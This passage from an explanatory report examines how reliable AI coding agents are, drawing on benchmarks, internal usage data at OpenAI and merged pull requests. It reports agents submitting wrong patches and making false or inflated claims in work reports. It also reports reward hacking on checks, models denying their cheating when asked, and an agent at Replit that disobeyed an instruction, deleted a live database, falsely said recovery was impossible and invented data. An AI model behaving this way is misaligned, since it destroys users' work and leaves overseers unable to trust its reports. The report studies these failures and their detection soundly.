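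The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current coding agents use models that reason this way, so they are probably less prone to the problem than the models that first showed it. However, the evidence comes from adding numbers, and Sinha and colleagues note that real agents also have to choose their actions, which leaves more room for error.

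An early mistake can also spread because later work depends on it, as when the agent in the billing case wrongly blames the invoice page. Careful reasoning at each later step won't help unless something contradicts the original diagnosis. Agents can therefore repair a broken tax calculation well, but they are bad at correcting a misunderstanding of the customer's complaint.

### What makes a programming job long

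*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a programming benchmark, gives some idea of which kinds of length matter. It includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which the agent reorganizes code without changing what the program does. The human solutions change between 35 and 2,073 lines. Success fell for every model as the required change grew, except for a small rise above 571 lines. Many of those largest tasks were mass renames, and renaming something in 80 files produces a long diff from a single decision. Agents had more trouble with changes that had to fit together across files, and even the best model often missed places that needed editing.

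The number of steps an agent takes is a poorer guide to success. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), experienced engineers wrote 100 change requests for codebases they knew, each with a hidden grader that awards partial credit. Seven models attempted each request five times in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps per run and Claude Opus 5.5 took 160, but their average scores were close (63.7% and 67.3%). Among runs of the same model, the number of steps barely correlated with the score (between −0.15 and 0.17).

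Longer runs did not score clearly worse, as they would have if every action carried the same independent risk of spoiling the job. Some of the extra actions are presumably checks and repairs, which lower the risk. The researchers excluded and repeated runs that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5, and this may have hidden some long failures. Still, a developer has little reason to expect a bad result just because an agent is working for longer than usual.

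### Repeated runs of the same task

GPT-5 always solved about a third of the METR tasks near its horizon, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, it would solve 62.5% of the full set at least once in three attempts and 37.5% all three times. An agent with an even chance on every task would solve 87.5% at least once and 12.5% all three times.

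SWE Atlas shows a wider spread than the GPT-5 illustration. Its 284 tasks cover refactoring, answering questions about a codebase and writing tests. Each agent attempted every task three times, and Raghavendra and colleagues report that scores typically fell by a factor of two to three between pass@3 (at least one success) and pass^3 (three successes). GPT-5.4, running in Codex, succeeded in 43.5% of its runs and solved 29.2% of tasks all three times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only 8% all three times. About two thirds of its successful runs were on tasks it always solved. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, succeeded in 31.6% of its runs and solved 14.4% of tasks all three times, so fewer than half of its successful runs were on tasks it always solved. A single success was therefore better evidence that the agent could solve the task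 reliably for GPT-5.4 than for Sonnet 4.6.

Failures can be just as repeatable. In one refactoring task, the agent had to replace a two-step procedure with a single function that reuses its result when called again. In all three runs, Sonnet 4.6 wrote a function that redid the work on every call and failed the same hidden test, so rerunning the job would have wasted money.

The strict grading in SWE Atlas may account for part of the variation. A model judged much of the work against a list of requirements, and missing one mandatory item counted as failure. An agent that produced nearly the same answer three times could therefore pass twice and fail once. When the judge graded 30 answers five times each, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the items. With about ten items per answer, the remaining inconsistency could still occasionally change a result.

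ExpertCrowd-SWE, published in November 2026, allows the same comparison for newer models over five runs. "Full marks" in the table means that a run met all of the grader's criteria.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with full marks | 23.4% | 26.6% | 8.6% |
| Tasks with full marks at least once in five runs | 36 | 47 | 25 |
| Tasks with full marks in all five runs | 15 | 9 | 1 |
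| Average spread of scores within a task (standard deviation) | 7.3 points | 13.6 points | 16.9 points |

Opus 5.5 can do more of these tasks, but GPT-6 Astra is more consistent on the ones it can do. Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude that Opus 5.5 is the better choice for someone who can run a job several times and verify the results, and GPT-6 Astra for someone who needs a single attempt to be right. The difference of 15 tasks to nine could partly be luck, but GPT-6 Astra's scores also vary less, which supports the same conclusion.

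These numbers are not failure rates for everyday work, because Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that current models found difficult, and full marks is a demanding standard. About four in five runs by the two leading models earned at least 40% of the available credit. In everyday work, too, a model's average can probably be stable while its individual results vary. Of the seven models tested, Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score from one round of runs to the next, but also the most erratic results on individual tasks. Its good and bad runs cancelled out over a hundred tasks, which would not happen for a developer with one job.

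Difficulty also depends on the agent. The task scores of GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 correlated at only 0.42, and on 14 tasks they differed by 40 points or more. When one keeps failing at a task, trying the other may be more useful than rerunning the first.

### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, tested whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. They compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using twelve measures in four groups:

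- **Consistency** covers whether five runs of a task end the same way, as well as how much the agent's actions and its use of time and money vary.
- **Robustness** is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when the researchers reword the request, change the format of the data or make its tools fail.
- **Predictability** compares the confidence an agent reports after finishing with how often it is right.
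- **Safety** combines how often an agent breaks a rule, such as charging the wrong amount, with how much harm that does.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run, even when the researchers used models whose deliberate randomness could be turned off and turned it off. Small rounding differences on busy servers can still make two runs differ. Most agents coped well with tool failures, but several did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. The agents' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates over time, but it did not consistently become more useful for telling right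 answers from wrong ones, which users need to do when deciding which results to check.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to approach a task. Their measure of consistency may also contribute, because a model that always fails a task is scored as perfectly consistent. If a model starts to solve some hard tasks occasionally after always failing them, it has become more useful, but its consistency score falls. The slow rise in reliability is therefore partly compatible with agents succeeding more often overall and succeeding in every run on more tasks.

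The results are only indirect evidence about programming. One of the two benchmarks, GAIA, contains 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The other contains the 26 airline customer-service tasks left from τ-bench's original 50 after other researchers found errors in 24. Neither tests whether an agent can change a codebase. A coding agent can run tests and correct itself in a way that an agent issuing a refund can't, so its runs might agree more often. But people word programming requests in many ways, so the finding about reworded requests could easily apply. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA, so programming may not follow either trend.

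SWE Atlas reports that the success rate rose from 37.4% with GPT-5.3 Codex to 43.5% with GPT-5.4, while the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 24.3% to 29.2%. From Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 41.9%, and the share solved in all three runs rose from 22.9% to 29.2%. In both cases, consistent success grew at least as fast, in proportion, as average success. These comparisons cover only one model update in each of two families, so they can't refute a trend over two years, but they show no sign that programming agents are becoming more accurate without becoming more dependable.

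Princeton's summary of the project, *Key Findings*, suggests that moderate reliability may be enough for coding assistants because people review their output, while an agent that acts without review needs to be much more reliable. An agent that is right 90% of the time could be useful with review but unacceptable without it. How much review helps depends on whether the reviewer can tell the wrong 10% from the rest.

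## Failures that look like successes

When an agent crashes or stops without changing anything, the developer knows that the job isn't done. A failure is harder to notice when the agent produces a plausible patch and a confident summary. An agent that fails less often can therefore leave more faults in the code. Suppose one agent fails on 20 jobs in 100, but 18 of the failures are obvious, while another fails on only ten, all of which look finished. A developer who accepts whatever looks finished gets two faulty changes from the first agent and ten from the second.

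### Wrong patches, five times out of five

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often agents submit incorrect work. Four models attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, ten from each of five Python projects, with five runs per task in the same basic harness. Mehta recorded how often each model submitted a patch and how often the patch passed the project's tests. The third row of the table shows the chance that a submitted patch was right, calculated by dividing the second figure by the first.

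| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that submitted a patch | 97% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Runs that solved the task | 65% | 50% | 44% | 18% |
| Submitted patches that were right | 67% | 71% | 44% | 18% |
| Tasks with a wrong patch in all five runs | 7 | 4 | 19 | 33 |

Gemini solved fewer tasks than Claude because it often ended a run without submitting a patch. The patches it did submit were at least as likely to be correct as Claude's. In all five runs of one task, Gemini repeated the same reading commands until it reached the 250-step limit. Those runs wasted money, but they were clearly failures. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, so all its failures looked like finished work.

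Mehta uses the term "silent semantic failure" only for the tasks in the last row, which account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 16% of Gemini's. But a developer who runs an agent once can be misled by any wrong patch that the agent presents as finished. By this broader count, about 40% of Gemini's failures were silent, as were over 90% of the failures of each other model.

Running the agent again and comparing the answers may not reveal a wrong patch, because on most tasks a model's five runs either all passed or all failed. In one task from the astronomy library Astropy, the right fix was to remove four lines that convert a certain kind of data. Claude and GPT-5 both misread the request as asking them to keep the conversion and warn users about it. Claude took 30 to 50 steps per run and GPT-5 took seven, and all ten patches were wrong.

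Mehta also found that a model's wrong patches for one task resembled each other far more than patches for different tasks did. This is weaker evidence of a repeated misreading than the Astropy case, because any two patches for the same bug will probably touch the same code. The differences between models are more informative, since Claude solved the most tasks even though its patches varied the most from run to run. Four models are too few to establish that variety is a good sign, but a developer can't assume that patches are right because they are similar.

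A second model is a better check, though not an independent one. On sixteen tasks, only one of the four models produced five wrong patches, so another model's answer might have exposed the problem. On seven tasks, at least three models each produced five wrong patches, and on eight tasks, no model succeeded in any run.

Instructions to be careful made little difference. When Mehta had Claude and GPT-5 explain the bug and their planned fix before editing, their success rates changed by less than two percentage points. When GPT-5 had to first write a test that failed on the existing code, its success rate stayed at 44%, although the number of tasks it failed in all five attempts fell from 19 to 16. An agent that misreads a request will presumably write a test based on the same misreading. No developer reviewed the agents' explanations in this experiment, so the results aren't evidence against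 plan mode.

Mehta also gave the models ten reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The right response was to change nothing, but each model edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of its runs. A patch is therefore weak evidence that the code had a bug.

Current agents probably do better than these figures suggest. Newer models have replaced all four that Mehta tested. The basic harness or the choice of tasks may also have lowered GPT-5's score, since its 44% is well below what the best models scored on SWE-bench Verified in August 2025. Mehta tested only Python. In languages such as Rust, a compiler checks the code before it runs and might catch some of the wrong patches.

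### False and unsupported claims in work reports

Developers often read an agent's report before its code, if they read the code at all. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared such reports with logs of what the agents had done. The logs came from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions that developers of public projects agreed to share. The paper calls a report unfaithful if it includes a claim about the agent's work that the log contradicts or does not support, though an unsupported claim may still be true. A missing test alone does not make a claim unfaithful.

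In one session, a user's plugin hung whenever its host program started. The agent rebuilt the plugin, tested it with a stand-in for part of the host program, and reported that it should start normally. The user tried it and it hung again. The agent had run the test, which passed in 19 milliseconds, but the test did not involve the services that the plugin would use in practice.

Yang and colleagues sorted 339 incorrect or unsupported claims by kind. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. A few claims fit more than one kind.

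| Category | Kind of claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success (69.3%) | Everything is done, when a required part is missing | 32.4% |
| | The code handles a condition that it does not handle | 20.9% |
| | A feature works, based only on an edit or a partial check | 16.5% |
| Misreported observations (13.3%) | A wrong or unsupported result of a check | 6.2% |
| | An action that did not happen as described | 3.8% |
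| | A wrong number | 3.2% |
| Faulty explanations (12.4%) | A guess about a cause, presented as established | 7.4% |
| | A wrong rule about how a tool or program behaves | 5.0% |
| Misattributed evidence (8.3%) | Work or results credited to the wrong feature or service | 3.8% |
| | Work or results credited to the wrong version | 3.5% |
| | Information credited to the wrong source | 0.9% |

In most of these cases, the agent had made real edits and run real checks, but it claimed more than they established. One agent submitted a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed for the previous version, and the new version had not started. A developer who checked only whether the agent had done some work would have missed the error.

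The table covers only problems that users noticed. A user soon discovers that a feature doesn't work, but may never learn that the agent gave the wrong cause for a bug, so faulty explanations could be more common than the table shows. Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions, whether or not anyone had complained, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.2%) and two or more in 100.

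An agent can complete a job and still misreport it, so this is not the share of jobs that failed. In one session, the agent created four to-do files as asked but reported the new total as 14 instead of ten. The sample comes from early adopters working in public, and Yang and colleagues could not confirm or refute every claim, so the share in other settings could be higher or lower. Still, a developer who accepts reports without checking them against the evidence will often accept something false. Once a user had challenged a problem, resolving it took a median of three more messages from the user and nearly six minutes of recorded agent time. One case in ten took more than half an hour.

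Software can catch many of these claims. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector on GPT-6 Astra, and it uses the categories above to compare each claim in a report with the log. They compared it with the same model given a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87% | 60% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 91% | 79% |

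The test covered 2,356 claims, and the published rates imply that about 480 were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed about 60 of these and raised about 40 false alarms, while the simple request missed about 195 and raised about 80. FaithDetector's advantage may be somewhat overstated, because its designers also wrote the rules for labelling the claims. The simple request still caught more than half of the unfaithful claims, and any developer could give it to a second agent with access to the log.

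### Passing the check without doing the task

Some agents pass checks by reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as meeting a task's checks while violating its intent. This differs from misreading the task because the agent's actions are aimed at passing the checks rather than doing the job.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios take place in 11 simulated settings, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing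 a boundary the agent should have respected.

In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a build cache, which stores files that several teams reuse when they build their software. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Anyone who checked only the free space would have thought the job had gone well.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but the gap between them and the worst is too large to be chance. Google's models are near both ends of the range, so the choice of model matters more than the choice of company. Faisal notes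 that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

A model that rarely cheats on one test may cheat more often on other work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told six leading models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the agents had no examples to copy, 33% cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a test of agents that use software tools, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Cheating is therefore most likely on jobs that an agent cannot easily do honestly. Developers would probably do better to describe the behaviour they want than to ask the agent to make the tests pass.

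Cheating is harder to detect when the reviewer has more to read. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports that a language model acting as judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases on short programming problems, and that extra hidden tests added little. In HackBench, a test from Meta, models must find the cheating commands in 169 logs of AI agents doing research (杨, 2026, *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*). The median log has over a million characters, and the logs average 264 commands, of which typically only one is a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cheats and false alarms. A second model used to review an agent's work will probably miss more cheating after a long run than after a short one.

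### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts the software its agent writes. According to his posts on X, he told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it then ran a command that deleted the app's live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When he asked, the agent admitted the deletion but told him that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway, and the restore worked.

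The false statement about recovery could have done more harm than the deletion, because someone who believed it would have started rebuilding the records by hand. Lemkin also said that the agent had earlier covered up bugs with invented data and misreported test results, so those failures had looked like progress until he examined them.

The agent said it had "panicked", but this explanation is no better established than the unsupported causes Yang and colleagues found in work reports. A language model asked for a reason will produce a plausible one, whether or not it is the real one. A more useful explanation is that Lemkin's instruction existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent still had access to delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.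 Carefully reading the code changes would not have stopped the command, but this separation protects the data even when an agent ignores an instruction.

Rare, destructive failures are hard to predict from an average success rate. If one job in 20 fails and takes ten minutes to fix, the average loss is 30 seconds per job, but if one in 1,000 destroys 200 hours of work, the average loss is 12 minutes. A developer could easily complete several hundred jobs without seeing the second kind of failure, and people who supervise automation tend to miss rare failures.

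Nobody has a good estimate of how rare these failures are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model classified 17.2% of them as involving destructive actions and 3.4% as causing severe harm, defined as irreversible or critical. The complaints are unverified, and nobody knows how many runs went without incident, so the risk per job can't be calculated from these figures.

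METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But finding the command that deleted a database in a log is useful only if a backup exists.

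### Whether an agent's confidence shows where to check

Developers could check much less work if agents were noticeably less confident when they got something wrong. Suppose two agents each get 80 jobs right out of 100. The first states 80% confidence on every job, which matches its success rate but doesn't show which 20 jobs went wrong. The second states 95% confidence on 80 jobs, of which 76 are right, and 20% on the other 20, of which four are right. Its confidence also matches its success rate at each level, but checking just the 20 doubtful jobs would catch 16 of its 20 failures. Checking 20 of the first agent's jobs would catch four on average.

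Rabanser and colleagues' results on stated confidence suggest that models have made more progress towards the first agent than the second. Those results did not come from programming tasks, and there is less evidence from programming. *Confident and Wrong* does not settle the question, because Mehta counted submitting a patch as a sign of confidence instead of asking the agents how sure they were.

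Asking an agent whether it did the job properly may not help either. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). An agent that has made an ordinary mistake may answer more accurately than one that has cheated, but it can only report errors it has detected.

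The length of a run is a weak guide to whether it failed silently. Mehta found that shorter runs were somewhat more likely to end in silent failure, with a correlation of −0.26. But that figure combines all four models, whose runs differed greatly in length: GPT-5 averaged about ten steps and Gemini averaged 78. Some of the correlation may arise because GPT-5 works quickly and always submits a patch, which wouldn't help a developer choose among GPT-5's own results.

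Comparing specific claims with the log is more promising, as FaithDetector's results suggest, and it lets a developer start with the claims that would do the most harm if they were false. But it cannot catch a wrong fix that the agent describes accurately. If the agent in the billing case had reported that it corrected the total on the invoice page and that all tests passed, its report would have been true even though customers were still paying twice.

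## How often delegated work succeeds in real use

A success rate from real use reflects the users' choices as well as the agent's ability. Users choose which jobs to hand over, step in when a run goes wrong, and often keep no record of whether the result was right. In a benchmark, the designers choose the tasks and nobody helps the agent while it works.

OpenAI studied how its own researchers use coding agents in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, and in a second report with the same main title, published on 18 November. For delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the later report estimates that agents completed 46% without intervention in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

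OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Much of the work these researchers delegate is programming, and in January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure.

### How OpenAI measured success

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded and to estimate how long a human would have taken, which served as the measure of difficulty. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and left any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users off its graph. It updated the method for the comparison between March and October, so the November figures may not match the September ones exactly.

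Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias the success rate in either direction. A researcher who is happy with a result may close the session without comment, which leaves no evidence of success, while an unhappy one will probably complain. That would make the published rate too low. But a failure that nobody has discovered draws no complaint either, and the classifier could count it as a success.

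The condition "without intervention" matters more. The September report found that over the previous six months, a human had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, the 35% that agents completed alone would be less than half of all successes, and the total success rate would be above 70%. The total could well be lower, because improving agents should need less help. Still, many of the tasks that agents did not complete alone probably ended with usable work.

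News coverage has sometimes treated tasks that agents didn't complete alone as failures. The summary of a TechRadar article by Udinmwen (2026) describes agents as failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks. In the underlying data, agents completed 25% of such tasks without intervention, so the other 75% includes any that a researcher and an agent finished together.

Interventions also differ in how much work they take. A researcher might need only ten seconds to type "use the newer dataset", a choice the agent could not have made. Another may have to find the agent's mistake and explain how to fix it, which could take as long as doing the job. OpenAI's headline figure counts neither task as a success. That is the right way to count for someone who wants to leave an agent running overnight, when nobody will be there to help, but it understates the agent's usefulness to someone working alongside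 it.

### Which tasks researchers delegate

Success rates varied more with the type of work than with its length. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) for problems, and on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users).

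With a difference this large, the average success rate can rise even if the agent hasn't improved at any kind of task. Suppose an agent's success rates stay fixed at these two values. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of its tasks, its overall success rate rises from 36% to 57%. That increase is almost as large as the one OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks. The mix of work did shift in this direction, since the September report lists monitoring among the activities that grew notably between January and August. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human doesn't remove the problem, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job fall in the same group.

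Other changes would have lowered the success rate. Researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks, and within any band they may have delegated harder ones as they gained confidence. OpenAI cautioned that changes in delegation may have affected the comparison. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement. The agents almost certainly improved, given how much benchmark scores rose over the same months, but the doubling from 23% to 46% does not measure by how much.

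OpenAI has some evidence that does not depend on a classifier. Its researchers now post less often in a main internal channel for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another human-staffed channel. Researchers evidently preferred asking an agent to asking a colleague, at least for troubleshooting. This doesn't show how often the agents' answers were right. In interviews for the November report, researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

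In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because the interns work under direction and because a system that can do some three-day tasks may still fail at many five-hour ones. A claim about what an agent can do is closer to pass@k than to pass^k, so it is little help in predicting whether the next job will succeed.

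Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a human supervises. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic put that share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It covers all of the company's AI research and development, not just the tasks people chose to delegate, but it doesn't show how often delegated tasks fail. A 26% share could occur with a success rate of 50% or 90% on those tasks.

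### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the internal data to argue that benchmarks badly mislead people about real work. Most benchmarks need tasks that a program can grade, so their designers tend to choose clear-cut tasks over the messier ones people face at work. Naam does not blame the designers, who had no real-world data, but he thinks the data now available should replace their projections.

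He compares 80% time horizons, converting models' scores on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index into horizons on METR's scale. For the same models, the converted horizon is 33 times as long as the one he estimates from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one he estimates from Google's. He takes Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document describing the model and its test results. The original version of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, overestimates the same data by factors of 111 and 114.

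In another comparison, Naam puts the converted 80% horizon of the leading models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times his estimate of Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. If the 33-fold ratio is based on the same OpenAI estimate, the matching benchmark horizon is about six and a half hours.

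OpenAI's published percentages make 12 minutes plausible. Two points are enough to determine a curve with METR's formula, and each band gives one point if typical tasks took about 2 hours 50 minutes in the first band and 5 hours 40 minutes in the second. The first two rows of the table show the resulting horizons. The remaining rows assume that some of the October tasks were impossible for anyone and show the horizon for the rest.

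| Tasks delegated at OpenAI | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| October 2026, if 20% were impossible | 4 hours 8 minutes | 44 minutes |
| October 2026, if 50% were impossible | 8 hours 10 minutes | 4 hours 29 minutes |

The 80% horizons in the first two rows are far shorter than the tasks in either band, so they depend heavily on the shape of the curve. This matters for Naam's second claim, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict, because he measured growth at 80% success. In the table, the 80% horizon grew by only about a third in seven months, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is faster than the seven-month doubling METR first reported, though slower than the recent 3.6 months. Whether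 progress in real use looks slow therefore depends on the success rate chosen. The 80% horizon matters more to someone who needs dependable results, but it is also less certain.

### How much of the gap is real

Naam's addendum responds to three objections, one of which is that Epoch's index may be the wrong measure for comparison. The conversion adds uncertainty, but METR's own measurements support a similar figure. METR's 80% horizons have been roughly a fifth of its 50% horizons, so a model with a 50% horizon of a 40-hour working week should have an 80% horizon of about eight hours, close to the six and a half hours implied by Naam's ratio.

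A second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data. Such a lead could explain part of the 133-fold ratio, which compares OpenAI's internal results with those of the leading models at the time. It wouldn't affect the 33-fold ratio, which compares results for the same models.

The third objection, that some delegated tasks are impossible, is more serious. METR checks that its benchmark tasks can be done, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that does not exist or speed up code that is already as fast as it can be. If more than one task in five were impossible at every length, no agent could reach an 80% success rate. But the table shows that impossible tasks alone cannot explain the whole gap. With 20% of tasks impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest is still only 44 minutes. About half of all delegated tasks would have to be impossible to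 bring that horizon near the benchmark figure, and researchers would be unlikely to keep delegating so many impossible tasks.

A larger problem is that METR and OpenAI may measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the code. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a human would take, and for work on OpenAI's own systems, that human could easily be a colleague who already knows them. In METR's small comparison, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If the same applied at OpenAI, Naam's 12-minute task would take between 1 hour and 3 hours 36 minutes on METR's scale. Systematic error in METR's human times could also move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, according to ErnestScribbler.

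A difference in timing and a moderate share of impossible tasks could together explain most or all of the 33-fold ratio. Nobody has shown that they do, because OpenAI has not had people new to its code attempt the same tasks. Until someone runs that test, the ratio is not a reliable measure of how much benchmarks overstate what agents can do.

The ratio is still a useful warning for anyone who compares a benchmark horizon with their own time estimates. The developer who thinks she could fix the billing bug in 20 minutes is basing her estimate on code she knows. On the October curve, a 20-minute task has about a 78% chance of success without intervention. Her odds may be better, because her job is not AI research and her codebase is probably simpler than OpenAI's. But a 78% chance does not justify handing the job over and leaving it unchecked, as she might have done after reading that agents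 can complete a week's work.

OpenAI's comparisons between tasks are also more reliable than its comparison over time. Researchers delegated both the monitoring jobs and the inference code during the same 11 weeks, and OpenAI reported both results on the same measure. The researchers may have chosen easier jobs in one category than in the other, but that choice would have to explain a difference of 54 percentage points.

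Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but says some components are being automated while humans remain involved. These findings are consistent with an agent that does single steps well but doesn't finish whole projects, and with the short internal horizons that Naam calculates.

### Changes that projects accepted

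Open-source projects provide evidence from outside the AI companies. On GitHub, people propose changes to a project's code by opening pull requests, which the project's maintainers decide whether to merge. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests that five coding agents produced between December 2024 and July 2025. Maintainers merged 69.3% of them. The table gives the rates for the main types of change.

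| Type of change | Pull requests merged |
|---|---|
| Routine upkeep | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| Build system | 72.5% |
| Refactoring | 71.2% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
| Performance | 55.4% |

Pinna and colleagues suggest that agents do better on well-structured tasks, and that reviewers may be less strict about documentation. A wrong sentence in a manual won't stop the program from running, so a maintainer can reasonably merge a documentation change after a quick read. The 16-point difference between documentation and bug fixes may partly reflect how carefully reviewers checked each.

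The researchers conclude that the type of task matters more than the choice of agent. This holds for most types, but not for bug fixes, where maintainers merged 83.0% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 80.4% from Cursor and 45.6% from Devin. The 37-point gap between Codex and Devin is wider than the 29-point gap between routine upkeep and performance work. Only six of 64 comparisons between two agents on the same type of task were statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, and five of those six concerned bug fixes.

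These merge rates look high next to METR's study from the same summer, in which researchers inspected 15 patches and found none ready to merge. The main reason is probably that METR judged an agent's first version, while many of the merged requests had gone through rounds of comments and corrections. Requests from GitHub's Copilot agent averaged 4.94 reviews each. A merge therefore means that the agent and the people working with it eventually produced something acceptable, much like OpenAI's successes with intervention.

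Users may also have discarded the agent's worst work without opening a pull request, which would keep those failures out of the data. This could also distort comparisons between agents, because one whose users screen its work first will look better than one that opens requests automatically. Codex requests received 1.39 reviews on average, and maintainers merged 77.9% of them, compared with 68.0% for Copilot. Codex's work may have been better, its users may have screened it more carefully, or its requests may have gone to less demanding projects.

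The way Pinna and colleagues chose their sample also affected the merge rate. They started with 33,596 pull requests to projects that at least 100 GitHub users had starred, and kept about a fifth. They dropped requests that were still open, which probably raised the merge rate, since maintainers often leave unwanted requests unanswered. They also required a review or comment from someone other than the request's creator. This removed changes merged without discussion, many of which were presumably simple and correct, but also requests closed without comment, so its net effect is unclear.

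Changes in what people delegate affect trends here, as they do at OpenAI. Devin's merge rate rose from about 60% to about 80% over 32 weeks, even though a growing share of its pull requests were for new features, which maintainers accept less often than average. This shift in tasks probably hid some of the improvement. The other agents' rates stayed roughly flat, but most had only 11 to 19 weeks of data.

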